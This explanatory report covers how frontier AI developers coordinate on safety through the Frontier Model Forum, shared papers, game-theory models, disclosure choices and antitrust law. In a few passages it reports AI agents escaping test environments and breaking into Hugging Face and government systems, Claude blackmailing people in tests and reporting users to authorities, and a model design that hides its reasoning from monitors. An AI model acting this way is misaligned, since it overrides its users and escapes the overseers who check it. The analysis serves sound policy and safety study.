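# How frontier AI developers use white papers and shared safety research to coordinate

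## Who shares safety work, and why rivals need to coordinate

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and they keep most of what they learn to themselves, but they share some safety work. The largest American developers write joint papers on how to test and guard dangerous models, warn one another privately about attacks, publish safety research that rivals can use, and occasionally run safety tests on a competitor's model. Most of this is voluntary, and a company can ignore a recommendation it helped write.

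Lawmakers and the AI industry differ on what makes a company a frontier developer. Lawmakers have used the computing power that goes into training a model. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), EU law sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10^26. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), prefers a standard that moves as models improve. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leader by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad to include more companies with something to contribute.

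The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several other companies train large models but are not members, including Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, DeepSeek in China, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI.

### What developers publish

A white paper describes a problem and recommends a practice without binding anyone. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has two series of this kind. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs. The earliest, from October 2023, covers the meaning of "red teaming" (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), and the latest, from July 2026, covers AI agents and biological tools. Five technical reports, the first of which appeared in April 2025, explain in more detail how a company can follow such advice.

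A safety framework is one developer's own policy. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The framework is a promise, but the company wrote it for itself and can change it.

A system card accompanies a particular model and reports what the developer tested and found. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in June the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, used it in testimony before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He cited two pages of the card for his statement in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

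Research papers report a finding together with the method, so that other people can repeat the work, and they can be written by people who don't work for a developer. Meserole also relied on one of these. In early 2025, Govind Pimpale and three colleagues forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would climb from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then reached 93%. Meserole argued that the new models' skill at hacking followed a trend that anyone could have seen coming, but that policymakers had mostly missed it, even though the forecast was public.

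AI companies also signed several pledges in late 2026. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not back it, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the call. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The signers of the Trump administration's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three documents, but the other signers varied.

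### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers published joint documents before the FMF existed. In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published a short set of best practices for deploying language models: prohibit misuse, mitigate unintentional harm, and collaborate with stakeholders. They created no standing body to revise the document or check whether anyone followed it. Only OpenAI later helped found the FMF.

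Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. These six companies were its only members when Meserole testified in June 2026, and the Forum has announced no change since.

The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It concentrates on large risks to public safety, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. It divides this work into four streams: biology, cyber capabilities, the security of the AI systems themselves, and safety frameworks. The narrow focus probably helps, because companies don't market their models for making pathogens and so lose no sales by taking a common position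 on them. Under an information-sharing agreement of March 2025, the members also exchange warnings in confidence.

According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires a company that wants to join to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The company must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations and safety research, and commit to at least three years of financial support. These conditions are the closest thing the Forum has to rules, but they govern admission. The page describes no later checks on members and no way for a member to lose its seat.

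The Frontier Model Forum is small and funded by members' fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of spending over the two years, and administration for between 35% and 42%. If the Forum spent all its revenue, less than $2 million went to programmes even in 2025. The report gives no headcount, but a budget of that size does not pay for a large technical staff, so much of the expertise has to come from members and outside specialists. For its biology papers, for instance, the Forum held bi-monthly meetings of a working group of internal and external experts.

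The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund, is separate from the budget and larger than it. The four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic backing from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first, but the FMF took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would wind down.

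Members also govern the Forum. The operating board, where they decide which problems deserve a paper, has six seats, one for each company, so nobody outside the industry has a seat. Its members come mostly from policy and public affairs. OpenAI sends its head of national security policy, Anthropic its head of global affairs, and Microsoft its chief responsible AI officer. An early Forum statement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to guide strategy, alongside an executive board. The Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

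The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, which may lobby. The FMF has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures. In practice, some of its work comes close to lobbying. In the same testimony he recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information channels before creating new ones, and clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum has also filed five written comments with US agencies since September 2024. Answering a government's questions differs from lobbying, but it lets the members put their case to the people who write the guidance.

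Other bodies do related work. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and others launched in 2016, brings companies together with universities and civil society groups and had 126 partners in 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) works on open standards that let AI agents from different makers work together, and had 305 member organisations ten months after its launch. Technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to promote safety and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body. It would be modelled on the US regulator for brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and would be free of government oversight, according to The Information's *Google,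 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### The coordination problem

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to add a month of testing before every release. If both do, they release a month later but avoid the kind of accident that would turn the public and the legislature against the whole industry. If neither does, they save the month and live with the risk. If only A does, A releases later and loses some customers to B, and an accident at B can still hurt A.

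The table illustrates this with hypothetical payoffs. Only their ranking determines what kind of problem the two companies face. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and *x* is what a developer gains by skipping the safeguard while its rival adopts it.

| Illustrative payoffs | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
| **A skips** | *x*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *x* be 3. If A expects B to adopt, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by skipping, so it adopts. If A expects B to skip, A gets 0 by adopting and 2 by skipping, so it skips. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a stag hunt. Neither company gains by skipping when the other adopts, but each may skip for fear of being the only one to adopt.

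The payoffs in the table determine how confident A must be that B will adopt before A does the same. If A thinks that B will adopt with probability *p*, then adopting is worth 4*p* to A on average and skipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so adopting is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will adopt will therefore skip, even though both companies would rather be in the top left cell. At 70%, it will adopt. In such a case, a credible statement of intent can be enough to get both companies to adopt without a regulator.

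Credibility matters because a developer that secretly plans to skip would also like its rival to adopt. It gets 3 if the rival adopts and 2 if the rival skips, so it has every reason to issue the same reassuring statement as an honest company. The statement alone therefore can't distinguish the two. Evidence that a skipper would find hard to produce does better, such as detailed test results, money already spent, or an outside examiner with real access.

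Now let *x* be 5, because the month saved wins customers the rival never gets back. If B adopts, A gets 5 by skipping and 4 by adopting. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 0 by adopting. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both skip and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each by adopting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and A may still skip even if it fully believes B's statement.

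Only a change in the payoffs helps here. A penalty of more than 1 for skipping reduces the lone skipper's payoff from 5 to below 4. This turns the dilemma into an assurance problem, in which each developer does better by adopting if its rival adopts too. A penalty of more than 2 makes adopting the better choice even if the rival skips. The developers can impose the penalty themselves, without a court, if they face the same choice with every new model and each can see what the other did. If B skips a safeguard, A can respond by dropping its own from then on. B then gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, which is a net loss if B values each round at more than a third of the one before. But the threat fails if A can't see that B skipped, or if B believes the next model could settle the race, since there would be no later rounds to lose.

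The heads of the companies disagree about which numbers are right, and in September 2026 they did so in public. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all endorsed the call. Their endorsements suggest an assurance problem, in which each company is ready to hold back if the others will. Amodei's plan also included third-party evaluators with permanent access to verify safety measures, and Musk wanted competitors to test one another's models before release. These proposals suggest that neither man thought statements were enough.

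Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposite view, that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In the table, this amounts to raising the 0. If adopting alone and skipping alone were each worth 3, a developer would do better by adopting regardless of what its rival did, and the two would have no need to coordinate. At the end of that same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, which gives Zuckerberg's view some support. But the cancellation followed weeks of disclosures about AI agents escaping their test environments, including OpenAI agents that had gained access to government websites in Australia and the United States. Another bad release would have been unusually damaging just then, so the episode is weak evidence of what a developer would do in a quieter month.

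The payoffs very likely differ from one safeguard to another. Warning a rival about a new way past a model's defences takes little effort and spares both companies a scandal. A company that holds back a finished model for months loses a great deal, and rivals that don't hold back gain correspondingly. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a company loses by taking a particular precaution alone than to argue over whether "AI safety" as a whole is an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma.

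Considering only two players also makes coordination look easier than it is. Suppose that one developer's failure to adopt spoils the result for everyone, and that A judges each rival separately. To be two-thirds sure that all five of the other FMF members will adopt, A has to be about 92% sure of each, or 96% if there are ten rivals. This is the harshest version of the problem, since an accident at a minor developer may do the others limited damage, but it shows why it matters that SpaceX, Mistral and the Chinese developers are outside the Forum.

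### Four ways a document can coordinate

A document can give developers a common reference point. The word "adopts" in the table assumes that A and B have the same safeguard in mind. If "thorough testing" means an afternoon at one company and a month at another, neither can tell whether the other has kept its side of the agreement. A shared definition removes that doubt. For example, an FMF brief of May 2025 describes the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. In an assurance problem, where the companies want to match each other, agreeing on what to match may solve most of the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a shared definition achieves nothing, because both companies already know what they are skipping.

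Shared work can also reduce what each developer spends on safety. With support from the AI Safety Fund, the research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with laboratory photographs that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot experiments on viruses. Developers' safety teams can use it without recruiting virologists to write their own. Suppose that such help saves 1 for any developer that adopts the safeguard. If being the only one to skip the safeguard yields 3, the confidence that A needs in B falls from two-thirds to one-third. If it yields 5, the same saving only makes A indifferent, and the two companies would need a larger saving to get out of the dilemma. These savings don't require the companies to trust each other, which is a considerable advantage among competitors.

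Publication also makes promises observable. A company's safety framework states what it will test for and do, and its system card reports what it then tested and found. Rivals, journalists and customers can compare the two. Without such a record, developers would not learn that a rival had skipped a safeguard, so they could not respond in the next round. But the company writes both documents, so outsiders can check its promises only against its own account of what it did. Checking them against what it actually did takes an examiner with access.

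Finally, a white paper can supply text for standards and law. Officials regulating a technology they do not build tend to start from whatever careful description exists. INCITS, an American standards organisation, already has a project under way for a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", and the FMF contributes to such standards efforts. Legislation can add the penalty for defecting that a prisoner's dilemma requires and voluntary papers lack. The drawback is that the regulated companies will have written part of the first draft, and they have an obvious interest in a rule that describes what they already do.

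## Deciding what to publish, share privately or withhold

A developer that finishes a piece of safety work can publish it, share it with other developers in confidence, tell a government, or keep it inside the company. The right choice depends largely on what the work is. Almost anyone could safely have a training method that makes models more honest, but many people could misuse a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards.

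Publishing safety research reaches the most people who can use it, including academics and developers outside the FMF. It also reaches attackers, and nobody can undo it. Private sharing keeps most attackers out, and a company's lawyers and press office may approve it more readily because it attracts no press coverage. But competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, and outsiders can't check work they never see. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FMF's information-sharing agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, but doesn't appear to cover ways of dealing with them. If so, developers can tell their rivals about a new attack privately but may have no similar way to share a better defence.

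A government is the natural audience when the people who need to act are outside the AI industry. It can ask its own experts to check a finding, and it can warn banks and power companies and repair its own systems. But the developer gives up some control, because officials may want a say in what it publishes later or in whether the research continues. Keeping work internal has no immediate drawback and reveals nothing to outsiders, but rivals may then release models that the work would have made safer, or pay their own staff to repeat it.

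A developer can also share different parts of one finding with different audiences. It might tell the public that a weakness exists, tell its rivals how to fix it, and tell only a government how to exploit it.

### What others can do with published work

A safety technique does more good when six companies use it than when only one does, and publication is the only way to reach developers that have no private channel to the company that found it. Publication also helps outside researchers. Without it, they have to guess what developers are working on, and they may repeat work that a developer finished a year ago or neglect an obvious question because they assume a developer is already studying it.

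Outsiders can also find mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One badly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why the first was much easier to check. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could hand over the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A machine-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

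Publishing the attacks did little harm, because neither affected a system in use. Publishing them may have helped a lot, since cryptographers are still choosing the schemes that will replace today's. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes.

Most safety research is harder to check than either attack. If a developer reports that a new training method made its unreleased model more honest, an academic can at best try the method on a smaller model. Publication lets others use such work, but it is weaker evidence that the results are correct than it would be in cryptography.

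### Reasons to hold back

The least controversial reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. If a developer finds a way to make a released model give instructions for a weapon, publishing the method would make it available to anyone.

Dual-use work, which improves both safety and capability, is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a method for making models do what people want. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more capable models. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can also help engineers make the model more efficient.

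Some safety researchers would publish much less. They argue that safety has to progress faster than capability, so a paper has to help safety more than it helps capability. Capability research has far more people and money, so a paper that both groups can use may well speed up capability more. Under a milder version of this view, researchers would publish interpretability work openly until it starts to yield large gains in capability, and then share it freely only within a network of trusted researchers at different organisations.

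Other researchers reply that ideas for improving models are plentiful and mostly wrong, while knowledge of which ones work is scarce, so a safety researcher who mentions an idea in passing gives little away. They add that people who are afraid to discuss how models work think less well about making them safe. This reply is persuasive for an academic with an untested idea, but less so for a frontier developer, whose papers usually include experiments on large models. Rivals can learn from those experiments which ideas are worth copying.

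*On closed-door AI safety research* also warns that papers describing AI systems that deceive people may make later models more likely to do so, because models learn from text on the internet. Alex Turner named this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", but he doesn't want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions. Developers can instead filter such papers out of the training data.

The remaining reasons serve the company rather than the public. Business customers pay for reliable models, so a method that makes a model more reliable is worth keeping secret. If governments tighten the rules, a developer that can already comply will have an advantage over those that can't. A company may also have found a safeguard that it considers too expensive to use, and publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. The post calls withholding important work for reasons like these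 "safety hoarding".

One reader objected that the commercial motive can't explain much secrecy about catastrophic risk. A customer gains almost nothing from choosing the supplier least likely to cause a global disaster, since everyone bears that risk regardless. The objection seems right, though it addresses only the commercial motive. It suggests that developers will keep to themselves work that improves the product, such as a way to stop a model from cheating on its tasks. If they withhold work on catastrophic risk, fear of embarrassment is a more likely reason.

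That fear has some basis. When Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests and tried to contact the authorities about users' wrongdoing, journalists attacked the company in many articles. Another reader of the post thought Anthropic was being punished for its openness. A third replied that Anthropic had presented the reporting of users as a desirable feature, though the system card had described the behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes". A press office watching this could reasonably conclude that saying nothing would have done the company less harm.

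### How much safety research stays inside

The post states with confidence that developers keep some safety research to themselves, but is much more tentative about why. Benign reasons probably account for most of it. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have, and a lot of useful safety engineering doesn't seem novel enough to write up.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both can be right, because French-Owen also wrote that the safety staff mostly dealt with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. OpenAI could publish nearly all of its small body of work on existential risk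 and still keep most of its safety work internal.

Gao also warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher told the post's author that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution.

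Similar complaints go back further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left the same year and, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, expected to be able to publish more freely at a non-profit. People who leave a company may be more critical of it than those who stay, but in each of these accounts the obstacle was the approval process.

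The clearest reported change of policy is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals', though the embargo isn't specific to safety research.

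Anthropic's practice seems to have changed less. The post reports conversations with two prominent members of its technical staff, one in late 2023 and the other in 2025. Both gave much the same account, that researchers are largely free to publish and that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The first also said that the policy was to publish safety research even if it hurt the company commercially. This is thin evidence, because it comes from only two conversations, both with people who still worked there.

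The post's best evidence for deliberate hoarding comes from the self-driving car industry. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry about why companies don't share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their companies an edge. But a self-driving car company must show that its car is safe before selling it. AI developers face no such requirement in most places, so they probably have a weaker motive to hoard safety knowledge.

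A count of each developer's safety papers over several years would be better evidence than any of these interviews, but the post left that for future work. Even a good count would leave out unpublished research. Ten papers would suggest openness if a team had completed twelve projects but not if it had completed a hundred, and outsiders don't know how many it completed. The post therefore proposed that auditors bound to secrecy see all of a developer's safety research and certify that the developer shares a reasonable amount of it.

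Its other main proposal was to support the FMF. A reader objected that some industry groups are powerful and independent while others are an easy way to get good publicity, so the FMF's existence alone showed little. The reader asked how many people it employed, what its budget was, and who sat on its board. The author agreed that it had been a mistake to recommend the FMF without independent evidence that it worked, particularly as the full agreement among its members isn't public. The FMF has a small budget and an all-industry board, which do little to reassure a sceptic.

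### What race models say about sharing

Economists and political scientists have built models of technology races that bear on what developers should share. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

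Each team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
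|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| ***e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, more information increases the danger. When capabilities are public, the leading team knows how safe it can be without being overtaken. If it leads by 0.25, it chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, disaster is less likely because the teams that take big risks are weak and seldom win.

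In the second row, where there is less enmity and capability matters less relative to cutting corners, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest. Real developers constantly test their own models, so they can't remain ignorant and must choose between private and public knowledge. Which is safer depends on how bitter the rivalry is and how much a team gains by skimping on safety.

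The model also assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by letting luck affect the outcome. In its model, rivals still race harder when they learn they are close together, but ease off when they learn they are far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

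Whether real people ease off is less certain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. A stylised game is very different from a company board's decision-making, but the result suggests that publishing impressive test scores could lead a trailing developer to take less care over safety.

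Secrecy about capabilities can make it harder for developers to slow down together, as several chief executives said in September 2026 that they wanted to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh from the same year in which two firms have more trouble keeping to a slower pace when they can hide what their systems can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount a related concern that Nick Bostrom raised in 2017, that competitive pressure could lead companies to close off development entirely, which would prevent outsiders from overseeing it.

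All of these results concern information about capability. When developers share a safety technique, the danger is that others will use the extra safety to move faster. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% risk of a serious accident for a given level of performance, and a rival publishes a technique that halves the risk. If the developer changes nothing else, its risk drops to 5%. If it uses the technique to build a more powerful model that brings the risk back to 10%, the public is no safer than before.

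Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which competition in some cases wipes out the whole benefit of a shared safety technique. Sharing makes things worse only if developers respond by taking more risk than before. In the model, this requires the technique to work at every level of performance and one particular formula to determine who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

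The model also implies that a shared technique helps most when the developers receiving it are reckless. A company that already builds the most powerful system it can cannot respond to added safety by speeding up, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. A fairly cautious company can speed up, so only a large improvement is sure to make it safer. An important limitation for dual-use work is that the model leaves out the possibility that a safety technique itself makes more powerful systems possible, as human feedback did for chatbots.

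A leader can also trade knowledge for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue the most dangerous technology, much as nuclear powers offered civilian reactor technology to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Money works less well because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard knows this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

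Under the models, then, sharing is the better choice for most safety techniques, even if the benefit is smaller than it looks, but there is no general answer for capability information. A system card usually contains both kinds of information, so a developer has reason to decide separately how much of each to include.

### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, they said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics but don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and recommended that everyone switch to those standards sooner. The companies didn't name the algorithms, and they withheld their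 methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

This division works because people can use the remedy without knowing the attack. A bank, for example, can replace its encryption without learning how someone might break the old version. With many flaws in AI models, though, a rival developer often has to see how an attack works before it can block it. Even the dates could show how quickly the unreleased AI models made the discoveries, which is the kind of information about capability that is sensitive in the race models.

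Anthropic had published its HAWK and AES attacks in July, when no system in use was at risk. It made opposite choices about similar work within five months, and the difference in possible harm seems enough to explain why.

When companies withhold details of a weakness, the public has to trust their account of it. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat. Earlier that week, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, the US National Security Agency had warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both statements can be true, but outsiders can't tell how much time is left before the threat becomes immediate. The companies' plans are more informative than their reassurance. They moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half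 of 2027, an expensive change that would be hard to explain if the problem were trivial.

Keeping a dangerous method secret also requires every developer that has it to stay silent. By contrast, one developer can publish a safety technique without anyone's permission, and all its rivals benefit. Agreeing on a joint statement was therefore useful in itself, even for two companies whose chief executives are rivals. But the statement can't bind a third developer that makes the same discovery, and such a developer can learn from the announcement that the search is worth making. The companies acknowledged that developers outside the United States are also doing this research.

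The government may have wanted to stop some research as well as keep the results private. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to questions. The companies appeared to be continuing the work, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but a weaker reason to make the models that find them widely available. Both companies said they were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping with attacks that exploit such weaknesses.

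### The OpenAI dismissals

Companies also have to decide who may speak to outsiders on their behalf. A dispute over this at OpenAI became public in October 2026, after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, an article described the design of a new OpenAI model, Astra, as improving its performance but making its reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI treated the article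 as a possible leak. It suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats on the messaging app Signal were deleted automatically after a time.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but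 gave no public details.

The researchers deny the leak. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Korbak said the stated reason for his firing was contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* cites the researchers' letter, which says Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor agents'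 thinking and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both sides agree that contact with outsiders was at issue, but they disagree about what the three disclosed and whether that contact was the real reason for dismissing them. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private matters or the information it wants to protect, but a company that wanted to get rid of critics could give the same explanation.

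The suspected leak shows how hard it can be to decide what to share. A design that makes a model's reasoning less visible is a trade secret because it improves performance. But outside safety researchers have good reason to want to know about it, because it weakens one of the main ways of catching a model that misbehaves. A policy of sharing safety information and protecting model designs doesn't settle such a case.

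The researchers' letter urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. It also asked the company to specify how employees may work with such organisations, so that they know what is allowed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI endorsed the three main recommendations but would have done so whether or not it meant to follow them. He considered clear rules on outside contact an early test of whether it did.

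OpenAI has since put some rules on publication in writing, though these apply to its auditors. On 16 November it signed agreements allowing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how removing it affects the conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

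Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The terms are still a useful model for other developers because they distinguish protecting secrets from suppressing bad news. They do less to address the worry Wang expressed after the dismissals, that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is really going on.

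## Keeping cooperation within competition law

Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) seldom restricts a developer that publishes its safety research, because the developer is acting alone. But the law applies when a developer makes an agreement with a rival or privately gives it information, even if both companies are only trying to prevent an accident.

### What US law prohibits

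Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court has long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output are illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

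Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applied these rules to AI developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Felstead concluded that, under the rule of reason, courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation, including cross-testing and the exchange of incident reports.

A joint slowdown is much harder to defend. If developers agree to hold back models or train them more slowly, customers get less than competition would have given them, so a court may well treat the agreement as a limit on output. Courts have made exceptions for unfamiliar arrangements and for products that can't exist without some agreement between competitors. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules of the game. Developers could argue that a safety pause is unfamiliar, but they can plainly sell AI models without one. The law firm Holland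 & Knight notes that agreeing to slow development looks very different to a court from agreeing to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

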